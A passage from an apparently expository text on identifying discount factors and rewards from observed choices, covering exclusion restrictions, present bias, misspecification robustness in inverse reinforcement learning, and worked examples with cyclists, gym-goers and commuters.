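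Suppose a cyclist decides every month whether to have their bicycle serviced. A serviced bicycle is fresh the next month. Without a service, a fresh bicycle becomes worn, a worn one starts to rattle, and a rattling one keeps rattling. The cyclist pays for a service in 10 per cent of the months when the bicycle is fresh, 20 per cent when it is worn and 50 per cent when it rattles. With $\lambda = 1$ and a reward of zero for the service, each row of the next table reproduces these percentages exactly.

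| Discount factor | Skip service, fresh | Skip service, worn | Skip service, rattling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.54 | 2.19 | 0.80 |
| 0.885 | 2.81 | 2.81 | 1.42 |
| 0.95 | 2.86 | 2.92 | 1.53 |

In the first row, the cyclist ignores the future and services a worn bicycle more often because it is already less pleasant to ride. This cyclist is a noisy version of the greedy planner in the earlier table. In the later rows, the cyclist's fear of the rattle explains more of the behaviour.

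Researchers often deal with this by fixing $\gamma$ at a plausible value such as 0.95. Abbring and Daljord object that such values often have no economic justification, since estimates of discount factors vary widely between populations and kinds of decision.

### An exclusion restriction

The observer can choose between the rows by assuming that some variable affects the cyclist's future but not the current reward. Economists call this an exclusion restriction. Suppose a worn bicycle is as pleasant to ride as a fresh one, and wear matters only because it leads to rattling later. Then a cyclist who ignored the future would service both equally often, so any difference in how often they are serviced shows that the cyclist cares about the future.

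Let $s_F$, $s_W$ and $s_R$ be the service rates for a fresh, worn and rattling bicycle. Skipping a service leads from fresh to worn and from worn to rattling, while a service always leads to a fresh bicycle. Comparing the log-odds of skipping in the first two conditions, we find that the immediate rewards and the value of servicing cancel:

$$\log\frac{1-s_F}{s_F} - \log\frac{1-s_W}{s_W} = \gamma\,[v(W) - v(R)].$$

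The softmax rule gives the soft value of any state as the action value of servicing minus $\log s$. The action value of servicing is the same in every state, so $v(W) - v(R) = \log(s_R/s_W)$. Therefore

$$\gamma = \frac{\log 9 - \log 4}{\log 2.5} = \frac{0.811}{0.916} = 0.885.$$

This picks out the third row, where the rewards for fresh and worn bicycles agree.

The estimated discount factor depends heavily on the restriction being exactly right. If the reward for riding a worn bicycle is 0.2 lower than for riding a fresh one, the discount factor is (0.811 − 0.2)/0.916, or 0.67. The assumption that servicing has zero reward also matters. If the reward for servicing a rattling bicycle is 0.5 lower than for servicing the others, $v(W) - v(R)$ rises to 1.416 and the discount factor falls to 0.57. The same choices fit both of these alternatives and the original assumptions.

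The estimate also needs a lot of data. With 1,000 monthly decisions in each condition, its standard error is about 0.19. The observer would have to pool many cyclists and assume they share a reward and discount factor.

An exclusion restriction has the advantage over the unrestricted model that data can contradict it. If the cyclist serviced a fresh bicycle in only 5 per cent of months, the formula would give $\gamma = 1.70$. No discount factor below 1 would then fit, so the observer would have to give up at least one assumption.

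The example has the same structure as Rust's 1987 study of Harold Zurcher, who decided when to replace bus engines. Abbring and Daljord doubt that the restriction holds there, since it requires running costs to be the same at two different mileages. They find it more plausible for health insurance. In one American drug plan, patients paid 25 per cent of costs once their yearly spending passed \$275, then the full cost between \$2,510 and \$5,726. A patient just below \$2,510 pays the same for a prescription today as one who has only just passed \$275. Finkelstein and colleagues argued that if the patient near \$2,510 already cuts back late in the year, that patient is concerned about later bills.

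### Why several discount factors can fit

Servicing the bicycle erases its history, which made the equation for $\gamma$ a straight line. In general, let $a_0$ be the reference action, with transition matrix $P_0$ and reward zero, and let $m(s) = -\log\pi(a_0|s)$. If the reward of action $a$ is the same in states $x_1$ and $x_2$, then with $\lambda = 1$

$$\log\frac{\pi(a|x_1)}{\pi(a_0|x_1)} - \log\frac{\pi(a|x_2)}{\pi(a_0|x_2)} = \gamma\,D\,v_\gamma, \qquad v_\gamma = m + \gamma P_0 m + \gamma^2 P_0^2 m + \dots$$

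Here $D$ is a known row vector that measures how much more action $a$ changes the next state, relative to $a_0$, in $x_1$ than in $x_2$. The left-hand side is the observed response, and $\gamma$ is the only unknown on the right. It appears twice, as the weight on the future and inside the value of the future, so the right-hand side can rise and then fall as $\gamma$ increases.

Abbring and Daljord give an example with three states and two actions in which the observed response is 0.04. As $\gamma$ increases, the predicted response rises to about 0.07 near $\gamma = 0.75$ and then falls, so it matches the observed response at both $\gamma = 0.34$ and $\gamma = 0.95$. At the lower value, the person cares little about the future but the difference in prospects is large, while at the higher value they care a lot about a small difference. If the probability of $a$ in the second state is 0.48 instead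 of 0.49, the observed response becomes 0.08, which is above the peak, so no discount factor fits.

Abbring and Daljord prove that, apart from a trivial case, an exclusion restriction leaves only isolated values of $\gamma$, and finitely many of them outside any neighbourhood of 1. If repeating the reference action for $\rho$ periods removes the effect of today's choice, at most $\rho$ values remain. For the bicycle, $\rho$ is 1, so at most one value remains. Magnac and Thesmar had guaranteed a single value with a different restriction, which compares the value of taking $a$ now and $a_0$ next with the value of taking $a_0$ twice. Abbring and Daljord note that economists can rarely defend a restriction on this comparison, and that applied papers often cite the result for restrictions on the reward itself, where it doesn't hold.

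A second restriction can remove the extra solutions. In another of their examples, one restriction allows discount factors of 0.17 and 0.90 and a second allows 0.07 and 0.90, so only 0.90 satisfies both. They then changed the choice probabilities by amounts too small to show at two decimal places. The two restrictions no longer had a common solution, and a set estimate that allowed for the error included all values from 0.10 to 0.28 and from 0.79 to 0.91. The observer would learn only that the person is either very impatient or quite patient.

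A deadline can also supply the restriction. The earlier result about deadlines assumed that the observer knew $\gamma$. If the reference action has a known reward and the other rewards do not change over time, the observer can also learn $\gamma$ by comparing the last two periods, provided the person's action in the second-to-last period affects what they can gain in the last.

### Adding present bias

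With quasi-hyperbolic discounting, the observer has to learn the present-bias factor $b$ and the long-run factor $\delta$. If the person may be partly naive, the observer also has to learn the present-bias factor that the person expects to have in future. This equals $b$ for a sophisticated person and 1 for a fully naive one.

Fang and Wang estimated a model of this kind in 2015 to study why women forgo mammograms, and reported evidence of present bias and naivety. They also claimed that, with enough exclusion restrictions, almost every data set the model can generate determines all the model's parameters.

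Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, showed that the claim has no implications for identification. Fang and Wang's proof relies on having more equations than unknowns. Under a condition that they did not check, a theorem from geometry then implies that no parameters satisfy the equations for almost every conceivable data set. Fang and Wang concluded that only the true parameters satisfy them. But the data sets that the model can generate all fall in the small set that the theorem excludes, so the theorem does not determine how many parameters fit them.

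In one of the comment's counterexamples, a model has two parameters and predicts three observations, each equal to the sum of the parameters. There are more equations than unknowns, and almost no triple of numbers fits the model. But a triple that does fit determines only the sum, however precisely we measure the observations. The objection doesn't settle whether Fang and Wang's parameters are identifiable, and Abbring and Daljord describe the partly naive case as an open question.

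Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, found a more concrete way to identify the discount function of sophisticated agents. Unlike Skalse and Abate's sophisticated agent, theirs foresees its own later taste shocks as well as its present bias. Each exclusion restriction gives one polynomial equation in $b$ and $\delta$, whose coefficients the observer can calculate from the data.

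With three periods and two restrictions, we can solve the equations by hand. In period 2 only one period remains, so the person's response $L_2$ depends on the product $g = b\delta$:

$$L_2 = gA.$$

Here $A$ is the known difference in what the person stands to gain in period 3. In period 1 the response is

$$L_1 = g\,\big[B + gC + (\delta - g)\,\bar C\big].$$

$B$ comes from the options in period 2. $C$ measures the difference in period-3 prospects if the person takes the reference action in period 2, and $\bar C$ measures it if they choose as they actually do. The first equation gives $g$, and the second then gives $\delta$ as long as $\bar C$ is not zero. (The solution printed in the manuscript has a wrong sign in one term.)

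Longer horizons can allow several solutions. If the restrictions apply at times $t_a$ and $t_b$ out of $T$ and the two polynomials have no common factor, at most $(T-t_a)(T-t_b)$ pairs $(b,\delta)$ fit. For restrictions in the first two of ten periods, this limit is 72.

Even when the solution is unique, it can be very sensitive to measurement error. Suppose $A = 0.5$, $B = 0.4$, $C = 0.1$ and $\bar C = 0.2$, and both responses are 0.30. Then $g = 0.6$, $\delta = 0.8$ and $b = 0.75$. If the observer measures $L_1$ as 0.33, the estimates are $\delta = 1.05$ and $b = 0.57$. If the observer measures it as 0.27, they are $\delta = 0.55$ and $b = 1.09$, which would mean a bias towards the future. An error of 0.03 in $L_1$ is typical when the observer has about 9,000 decisions in each of the two states and the person chooses each action about half the time.

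Abbring and colleagues conclude that the two factors are usually identified but hard to estimate separately, although their product is easy to estimate. The factors enter the equations almost interchangeably. The conflict between the person's present and later preferences separates them, but exclusion restrictions capture this conflict only indirectly. Abbring and colleagues report the same difficulty in an application to margarine purchases, but the 2025 version of the manuscript omits those estimates because Abbring can no longer access the data.

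*Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Tsubota, 2022) gives a more optimistic result. It also assumes a sophisticated person, but adds the assumption that rewards do not change over time. If there are $J$ states, the observer needs $J-1$ suitable pairs of actions or states with equal rewards, and at least $3J-1$ periods of data. Changes in behaviour as the horizon approaches then determine unique values of $b$ and $\delta$, provided those changes are varied enough.

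Tsubota tested an estimator on simulated people who made 16 decisions each in a world with five states. The table gives the average estimates, with standard errors in brackets.

| | True value | 2,000 people | 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, constant term | 0.5 | 0.494 (0.026) | 0.496 (0.012) |
| Reward, slope | −0.2 | −0.199 (0.009) | −0.199 (0.004) |
| δ | 0.9 | 0.819 (0.288) | 0.890 (0.152) |
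| b | 0.85 | 0.795 (0.302) | 0.830 (0.197) |

He describes the performance as good, which is true of the reward estimates. But even with 160,000 decisions, an error of one standard deviation in $b$ would be enough to make the present bias disappear. The simulation also used favourable conditions, since the model was exactly right, the reward was a straight line, and the search for the reward parameters started within 5 per cent of their true values.

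### When a person finally does the task

Heidhues and Strack showed in 2021 that an observer may learn almost nothing about present bias from the timing of a single task, although people often take procrastination as a sign of it. In their model, a person can complete a task once before a deadline, and the net benefit of doing it is drawn independently each day from a fixed distribution. Whatever their $b$ and $\delta$, someone who has not yet done the task is more likely to do it on a given day as the deadline approaches. Conversely, any rising pattern of these probabilities fits any $b$ and $\delta$ for some distribution of benefits, whether the person is sophisticated or naive.

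Suppose students have two days to submit a form. On the first day 30 per cent submit it, and on the second day 50 per cent of the remaining students do. Let the net benefit of submitting on either day be −1 with probability 0.5, 1 with probability 0.2 and a larger number $H$ with probability 0.3. Students who miss the deadline get nothing, so those who still have the form on the second day submit it if the benefit is positive. On the first day, waiting is therefore worth $b\delta(0.2 + 0.3H)$.

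With $H = 5$ and no discounting, waiting is worth 1.7, so the student submits on the first day only if the benefit is 5. With $H = 20$ and $b\delta = 0.3$, waiting is worth 1.86, so the student submits on the first day only if the benefit is 20. Both students match the data exactly, even though the first is patient and the second is very impatient but sometimes has a day when the form is no trouble.

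The earlier results depend heavily on the assumption about taste shocks. An observer who knows that the shocks have a Gumbel distribution can work out how much the person can expect to gain by keeping an option open. Abbring and Daljord cite a result by Norets and Tang that an observer who knows almost nothing about the shock distribution cannot rule out any discount factor between 0 and 1.

### Choices that show a change of mind

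Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by offering rewards of known size on stated dates. If someone is indifferent between \$80 today and \$100 next week, and between \$95 next week and \$100 the week after, then $b\delta = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.95$, which gives $b \approx 0.84$. This assumes that the person values money in proportion to its amount and spends it on the day it arrives. People with savings or a credit card can spend before or after the money arrives, so their answers may reflect interest rates or a shortage of cash.

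Both answers also come from the same day, so they cannot show a change of mind. In an experiment published in 2015, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger looked for such changes in students' choices about work instead of money. The students divided tedious tasks, such as transcribing blurred Greek letters, between two dates a week apart. They made the division in advance and again on the first date, and a random draw decided which division they had to carry out.

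To see how this reveals $b$, suppose that doing $e$ tasks in a day has a cost of $e^\alpha$ with $\alpha > 1$, and that the student must do 50 tasks in total. In advance, both dates are in the future and $b$ cancels. The student minimises $e_1^\alpha + \delta e_2^\alpha$, where $\delta$ is the discount factor for a week, and so chooses $(e_1/e_2)^{\alpha-1} = \delta$. On the first date, the right-hand side becomes $b\delta$. Dividing one condition by the other gives

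$$b = \left(\frac{e_1/e_2 \text{ on the day}}{e_1/e_2 \text{ in advance}}\right)^{\alpha-1}.$$

The long-run factor cancels, so the observer no longer has to separate it from $b$. A student who planned 25 tasks for each date and then chose 23 and 27 has $b = 0.91$ if $\alpha$ is 1.6, and 0.85 if $\alpha$ is 2. The experimenters could estimate $\alpha$ because they varied how many tasks on one date replaced a task on the other.

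On average, the students allocated about 9 per cent fewer tasks to the first date when they chose on that date than when they chose in advance. The estimate of $b$ was about 0.89 for work and 0.97 for money. An observer who applied the estimate for money to work would therefore miss most of the present bias. The estimate for transcription tasks may likewise be wrong for visits to the gym.

A single change of plan could also have a cause other than present bias, such as an unexpected essay due the same day. Averaging over many students cancels out surprises that are good as often as bad, but it does not correct for students who regularly overestimate how much free time they will have, because their plans shift in the same direction as those of a present-biased student.

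The experimenters also let the students bind themselves by making the draw much more likely to pick the earlier division. When this was free, 59 per cent accepted, but few would pay much for it. Those who accepted the free offer had on average shown more present bias in their earlier choices. Such an offer is informative because a person with consistent preferences and no doubts about the future gains nothing from restricting their later choices. Abbring and colleagues suggest basing methods for estimating discount functions on this kind of evidence, and knew of no dynamic discrete choice study that had formally done so.

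Demand for commitment can also reveal the reward. The ordinary choices of the sophisticated gym-goer with $d(t) = 1/(1+t)$ left the benefits of exercise, $e$, completely open, even when the observer knew the membership fee. The price this person would pay for the earlier device that forces them to exercise can fill the gap. With the other rewards adjusted to fit the usual choices, buying the membership and exercising is worth

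$$-1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(-1 - \tfrac{e}{2}\big) + \tfrac{e}{3} = \tfrac{e}{12} - \tfrac{3}{2}$$

from the start, compared with zero for going home. For $e = 30$ this gives the same price of 1 as before, while someone with $e$ below 18 would not want the device even for free. If the observer can convert the highest price the person would pay into units of reward, that price reveals $e$.

In practice the price may understate $e$, because a gym-goer may want to keep the option of staying at home in case they fall ill. The method also fails for naive people, who would pay nothing for the device.

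## Reward inference with the wrong decision model

Discount functions are hard to learn, so an observer will often infer a reward with the wrong one. Under the true decision model, the person's actual reward always fits their choices, but the answer is ambiguous because other rewards fit too. If the model is false, the actual reward may not fit, and then every reward that does fit is wrong. The observer usually can't detect this error from the data, because some reward still fits the choices perfectly.

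In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) cite evidence that human data differ detectably from data generated by the standard models of human behaviour. They ask which errors in the model make the inferred reward wrong.

### The gym-goer read as an exponential discounter

The naive gym-goer with $d(t)=1/(1+t)$ and $\lambda=1$ buys a membership 73 per cent of the time and, after buying, exercises 27 per cent of the time. Suppose an observer knows the temperature but assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent with $\gamma=0.9$. The observer infers from the log-odds that, at the start, buying is worth 1 more than going home and that, after the purchase, exercising is worth 1 less than going home.

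As before, we set the reward for going home to zero in both states and let $e$ be the reward from the benefits of exercise. The reward for exercising must then be $-1-0.9e$. In the observer's model, the best action after buying is to go home, which has value zero, so the value of buying must come entirely from its own reward, which must be 1.

The true reward for buying is −1, but the observer concludes that the person enjoys paying the fee. If the observer knows that the benefits are worth 30, they infer a reward of −28 for exercising instead of −16.

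| Plan | Return under the true reward, γ = 0.9 | Return under the inferred reward, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and exercise | 8.9 | 0.1 |
| Go home at once | 0 | 0 |
| Buy, then go home | −1 | 1 |

The best plan under the inferred reward is the worst under the true reward, including when judged by the person's initial preferences or without discounting. Changing $\gamma$ would not help, because buying and going home would still return 1, while buying and exercising would return $1-\gamma$.

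An observer who knows that nobody enjoys paying fees might notice that keeping the reward for buying at −1 requires a reward of 2.22 for going home with a membership. That looks odd, but the observer could explain it as pride in being a member.

An observer who uses the exponential model wrongly becomes certain that this person does not want to be fit. The correct naive model would leave open the possibility that they do.

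The error in the inferred reward depends on how the person plans. The next table shows the same calculation for all three types of hyperbolic agent, assuming the observer knows that the benefits are worth 30.

| Type of agent | Inferred reward for buying (true: −1) | Inferred reward for exercising (true: −16) | Best plan under the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1 | −28 | Buy, then go home |
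| Sophisticated | −1 | −28 | Go home at once |
| Resolute | −0.8 | −25 | Buy and exercise |

The observer gets the best plan right only for the resolute agent, who does not change their mind after buying.

### A definition of robustness

To say which errors are harmless, we need a standard for when two rewards are close enough. Skalse and Abate use an equivalence relation, written $\equiv$. Let $f$ be the decision model that the observer assumes and $g$ the one that the agent follows. Then $f$ is robust to misspecification with $g$ if it meets four conditions:

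1. If $f(R_1)=g(R_2)$, then $R_1\equiv R_2$. Here $R_2$ is the agent's true reward and $R_1$ is any reward that the observer might infer from the agent's behaviour, so every possible answer must be close enough to the truth.
2. If $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$, then $R_1\equiv R_2$. The observer must also get a good enough answer when the model is true. Without this condition, a model could count as robust by luck, if it confused two very different rewards but the agent never produced the behaviour that exposes the confusion.
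3. Any policy that $g$ can produce, $f$ can produce too. Otherwise the observer might see behaviour that is impossible under the assumed model, and the result would depend on how the particular algorithm handles it.
4. $f$ and $g$ are different. This is only a matter of wording, since a true model is not misspecified.

They use two standards of closeness. Under the weaker one, two rewards are equivalent if they have the same optimal policies. Under the stronger one, the two rewards must give the same ordering of all policies. They prove that this happens exactly when the rewards differ by potential shaping, redistribution over next states and multiplication by a positive number.

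If $f$ meets the second condition, it is robust to $g$ exactly when $g(R)=f(t(R))$ for some transformation $t$ that maps every reward to an equivalent one. That is, the agent must behave as the observer's model predicts for someone with an equivalent reward. This is sufficient because if the observer infers $R_1$ from $g(R)$, then $f(R_1)=f(t(R))$, so $R_1\equiv t(R)\equiv R$. Conversely, if $f$ is robust to $g$, we can let $t(R)$ be any reward that the observer might infer from $g(R)$.

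### Which errors each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate apply this test to the three standard models.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the agent takes every action sometimes and its most frequent actions are exactly the optimal ones | Wrong temperature |
| Entropy-regularised | Wrong temperature, and others with no simple description | Wrong temperature |

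The middle column shows why inference with the Boltzmann-rational model failed for the gym-goer. After buying, the naive person most often goes home, although exercising is better at $\gamma=0.9$. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality always treats the most frequent action as the best one, so they cannot discover that someone usually makes a mistake.

Preserving the best policies is a much weaker guarantee than preserving the ranking of policies. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational commuter with the original rewards has a temperature of 1 at home and, being tired, 10 at the bus stop. An observer who assumes a temperature of 1 everywhere correctly infers that walking and taking the bus is best, but estimates the gap between bus and taxi at 0.4 instead of 4. The observer therefore concludes that walking and taking a taxi beats cycling by 1.04, when it is really worse by 2.2, and would wrongly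 recommend it during a bus strike.

An observer who mistakes an entropy-regularised agent for a Boltzmann-rational one can even infer a reward with a different best policy. In the earlier two-state example, the observer infers that staying in B and going to A are equally good. Under the reward in the first row of that example's table, going to A is better by 0.42.

The optimality model tolerates no error because each set of optimal actions corresponds to exactly one class of equivalent rewards. If the agent's behaviour fits the model but differs from the model's prediction for its true reward, the inferred reward will have different optimal policies from the true one. This result does not cover noisy agents, whose behaviour is usually impossible under the optimality model. The effect of noise on an algorithm that assumes optimality depends on the details of the algorithm.

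In his thesis, Skalse roughly explains why the noisy models are robust to a wrong temperature. Describing a policy takes $|S|(|A|-1)$ numbers, and describing a ranking of policies takes one fewer, because the scale of the reward does not affect the ranking. A continuous model that can produce every noisy policy therefore has one number beyond those that describe the ranking, and in both noisy models this number is the temperature.

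None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even by the weaker standard. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) call the discount factor result somewhat surprising, since researchers often choose the discount factor arbitrarily and may have no way to check it afterwards. Their 2022 paper suggested that a nearly correct discount factor would presumably give a nearly correct ranking, but an equivalence relation cannot measure how close two rankings are.

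### How far apart two rewards are

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces the equivalence relation with a distance. A model is then $\epsilon$-robust if the inferred reward is always within $\epsilon$ of the true one, and the other conditions change in the same way.

The ordinary distance between two lists of rewards would be a poor measure of how differently they rank policies. Doubling every reward can give a list that is far from the original but ranks policies the same way. A list of very small rewards is close to its negative, but the two rank policies in opposite orders.

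To avoid this, they first standardise each reward. Among all the rewards that differ from it by potential shaping and redistribution, they take the one with the smallest sum of squares, then rescale it to length 1. The distance is half the length of the straight line between the two results. If the angle between them is $\theta$, the distance is

$$\sin(\theta/2).$$

This is the earlier scale from 0 (same ranking) to 1 (opposite rankings). Skalse and Abate describe rewards at a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, but 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and orthogonal rewards are about 0.71 apart.

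This distance limits how much we can lose by relying on the wrong reward. If we switch policies because the inferred reward favours the new one, the loss in true reward is at most a constant times the distance times the gap between the best and worst policies. Some such switch always loses at least a smaller constant times the same product.

In the gym example, we can use the five rewards that the person can receive to calculate the distance at $\gamma=0.9$. The exponential observer infers a reward at distance 0.91 from the true one for the naive person, 0.94 for the sophisticated person and 0.16 for the resolute person. The distance is slightly larger for the sophisticated person than for the naive one, even though the recommended plan is less harmful, because the reward inferred for the sophisticated person ranks buying and exercising last.

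The robustness test also applies here. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised agent stays within $\epsilon$ of the true reward only if the agent behaves as that model predicts for some reward within $\epsilon$ of the agent's own. Skalse shows that, for $\epsilon$ below 0.5, the standardised reward can then change by at most a fraction $\sin(2\arcsin\epsilon)$ of its length, not counting changes that preserve the ranking. For $\epsilon=0.1$ the fraction is about 20 per cent. The 2024 paper gives about half that, because its formula omits the factor of one half in the definition of the distance.

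### Why a slightly wrong discount factor can matter

The 2024 paper shows that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward. If potential shaping does not change a model's predictions, the model is not $\epsilon$-robust to any error in $\gamma$ for any $\epsilon$ below 0.5. This holds in every environment where the agent's actions affect where it goes.

For example, suppose a commuter discounts at 0.9, while an observer assumes 0.89 and also uses 0.89 to compare policies. The commuter receives a reward of 0.9 for walking to the stop, −1 for taking either the bus or the taxi, and 0 for cycling. This reward is pure potential shaping at $\gamma=0.9$. Either route through the stop returns $0.9-0.9=0$, the same as cycling, so the commuter is indifferent and chooses evenly. If we reverse the sign of every reward, the commuter still chooses evenly.

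At $\gamma=0.89$, a route through the stop returns $0.9-0.89=0.01$ under the original reward and $-0.01$ under the reversed one. One reward favours walking and the other cycling, so they rank policies in opposite orders, and the distance between them is 1.

The observer sees the same choices in both cases, so it must return the same answer. By the triangle inequality, the distances from this answer to the two rewards add up to at least 1, so at least one distance is 0.5 or more. The argument does not depend on the size of the gap between 0.9 and 0.89.

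If we instead compare policies at the commuter's own discount factor of 0.9, the ambiguity comes from the observer's model. A reward that is pure shaping at 0.89 and its negative fit an even split equally well, but they give opposite rankings of policies at 0.9. The observer could return either, even if the choices came from someone who discounts at 0.89. In both cases, the large error in the proof comes from rewards that one of the two models can't distinguish.

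The best and worst policies in this example differ in value by only 0.01, so choosing the wrong one matters very little. The standardised distance does not reflect this, because it rescales every reward to the same length. Adding a large multiple of the shaping reward to an ordinary reward makes the choice of policy matter more, but this requires extreme reward values, like the earlier reward of about 140 for the bus.

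If an observer infers a Boltzmann-rational commuter's reward with the wrong discount factor $\gamma$, then plans with that reward and the same wrong $\gamma$ in the same environment, the plan will still consist of the commuter's most frequent actions. These are also the best actions under the commuter's own reward and discount factor. The error causes problems when the observer uses the inferred reward in a new environment, combines it with a different discount factor, or reads it as a description of what the commuter wants.

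### Other small errors

A similar argument applies to errors in the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate give the example of a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to go right is equally likely to move right, up-right or down-right. Trying to go right is worth 1 on average if each of these moves is worth 1, but also if moving up-right is worth 5 and the other two moves are worth −1. (Their figure has 3 instead of 5, which gives the wrong average.) With matching changes for the other directions, the agent behaves identically under both rewards. But if the ground were firm, going right would be worth 1 under one reward and −1 under the other. An observer who wrongly believes the ground is firm cannot infer a reward close to both.

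They also consider an agent whose policy is always within some small amount of the model's prediction. The observer's error stays small if and only if the model assigns clearly different policies to clearly different rewards. No continuous model does this for all rewards. With $\lambda=1$, someone who prefers the bus to the taxi by 0.002 takes the bus 50.05 per cent of the time, and someone with the opposite preference takes it 49.95 per cent. A tiny deviation from the model can therefore prevent the observer from telling the two apart.

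Excluding very small rewards does not avoid this, because adding a large shaping term to a tiny reward makes it as long as we like without changing how it ranks policies. Still, the people in these examples care very little about what they choose, so mistaking one for the other does them little harm in absolute terms.

The 2024 paper leaves open whether a similar result on wrong discounting holds for hyperbolic discounters, and Skalse also leaves hyperbolic discounting to future work. The earlier result on changing the discount function in nearly every environment (Theorem 9) partly answers the question for naive and sophisticated agents. Suppose the observer and the person give the next step different weights, and we judge rewards by their best policies at some $\gamma$. Then $\gamma$ must differ from at least one of these weights. If it differs from the person's weight, two rewards with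 different best policies can produce the same behaviour, and the observer returns the same answer for both. If it differs from the observer's weight, the observer's model is too ambiguous to identify the best policy. The observer therefore has no guarantee of finding the best policies, however small the error in the one-step weight. This argument does not show how large the resulting error in the reward is.

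### Whether ordinary errors are this harmful

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also found that small biases, if chosen adversarially, can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But they reached a more optimistic conclusion, because they gave conditions under which the reward error grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. They supported this with simulations and human data.

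The main condition is strong log-concavity, which means the fit to the data gets worse at a guaranteed rate as we move away from the best-fitting reward. In a single choice between two options with $\lambda=1$, this rate depends on $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of choosing the better option. If the true gap in reward is 1, then $p$ is 0.73, and a bias that lowers $p$ by 0.0005 changes the inferred gap by only 0.0025. If the true gap is 7, the person almost always chooses the better option, and the same bias changes the inferred gap by 0.44.

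Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward, which rarely exists, and do not establish whether strong log-concavity usually holds. They also criticise using the ordinary distance between rewards, for the reasons given above. The first objection is decisive if the reward can be anything, because potential shaping changes the reward without changing the fit. It is much weaker if the observer already knows most of the reward.

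For example, suppose the observer knows that the original commuter's reward is −1 for walking and −6 for cycling. A Boltzmann-rational commuter with $\gamma=0.9$ values walking to the stop 1.4 more than cycling. An observer who assumes a discount factor $\gamma'$ infers a reward of $-3.6/\gamma'$ for the bus. With $\gamma'=0.89$, the inferred reward is −4.04 instead of the true −4, so a small error in the discount factor causes a small error in the reward.

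Skalse shows that restricting only the true reward does not avoid the results about discount factors and transitions, because for every true reward there is another that fits the same choices but is far from it under other parameters. Changing only how the algorithm picks among the rewards that fit does not help much either. But restricting both the true and the inferred reward to the same limited set makes some errors harmless. In one of his examples, every episode has two steps and the agent receives a reward only on the second. A wrong discount factor then multiplies every value by the same number, which has the same effect as a wrong temperature.

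The worst-case theorems and the proportional bound therefore make different assumptions about which rewards and errors can occur. The theorems allow any reward, including the extreme ones needed to turn a small error in $\gamma$ into a large error in the ranking. The bound applies if the data determine the reward and the model's predictions are nearly right. Present bias can make those predictions so wrong that a bound proportional to the error offers little protection. With the gym-goer's true reward, the Boltzmann-rational model at $\gamma=0.9$ puts the probability of buying, and of exercising after buying, above 99.9 per cent each, when the true figures are 73 and 27 per cent.

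Knowing part of the reward also helps the observer notice this kind of error. Suppose the observer knows every reward in the gym example except the benefits, $e$, and still assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent with $\gamma=0.9$. The naive person's choices after buying imply that $e$ is 16.7, but the decision to buy implies 20.2. The maximum-likelihood estimate is about 18.5, well below the true 30, and the observer would recommend going home at once. Strong log-concavity also fails here, because the likelihood has a second peak at 16.7 that is almost as high.

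At the best-fitting value, the model predicts that the person will buy 41 per cent of the time and then exercise 67 per cent of the time. A few dozen observations would usually show that these predictions are wrong. When the observer let every reward vary, the same false model fitted the choices perfectly.

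## Experiments on inferring preferences from time-inconsistent choices

Researchers modelled time-inconsistent agents in reward inference about ten years before anyone proved theorems about what such agents' choices reveal of their rewards. Skalse and Abate point out that these earlier papers do not formally describe which rewards their algorithms can identify. The algorithms still returned answers, so something other than the choices must have narrowed the set of rewards in each study.

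### The restaurant grid

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses a small grid on which an agent walks to one of four places to eat: two branches of a donut chain, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop. Each gives one reward on arrival and another one step later, so a donut can be tempting when the agent is nearby but give little reward afterwards.

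Alice, a naive hyperbolic agent, sets out for the café by the shortest route, but goes into the farther donut shop when she passes it. Beth, a sophisticated hyperbolic agent, foresees that she would do the same and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

Suppose that each restaurant gives a single reward on arrival and that the agent discounts a reward $t$ steps away by $1/(1+t)$. The nearer donut shop is 4 steps away, the farther one 5 and the café 8. Alice skips the nearer shop, so a ninth of the café's reward must exceed a fifth of the donut's, which makes the café worth more than 1.8 donuts. One step from the farther shop, the café is still 4 steps away. She goes into the shop, so half the donut's reward must exceed a fifth of the café's, which makes the café worth less than 2.5 donuts. If Beth's detour takes 10 steps, the café must be worth between 2.2 and 2.5 donuts to her. If it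 were worth less, she would go straight to the nearer donut shop, and if it were worth more, she could walk past the farther one without being tempted in.

The conclusion that Alice is naive depends on the two donut shops being equally good. A consistent person who liked the farther shop better would take the same route. Evans and colleagues rule this out by giving both shops the same reward. Only restaurants have unknown rewards in the model, so it also cannot explain Beth's detour as a preference for long walks.

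Within this restricted class of rewards, the observer must infer the agent's rewards, its type, its discount parameter $k$, its temperature and its beliefs about which restaurants are open. Evans and colleagues put a uniform prior on a bounded range for each of these, replaced the continuous ranges with a grid of values, and computed the probability of every combination given the observed route. From Alice's route, they inferred that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive.

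(These agents expect their later choices to be noisy, unlike the noisy agents of Skalse and Abate. The naive one overestimates the noise, because it predicts its later choices from discounted rewards, which differ less from one another.)

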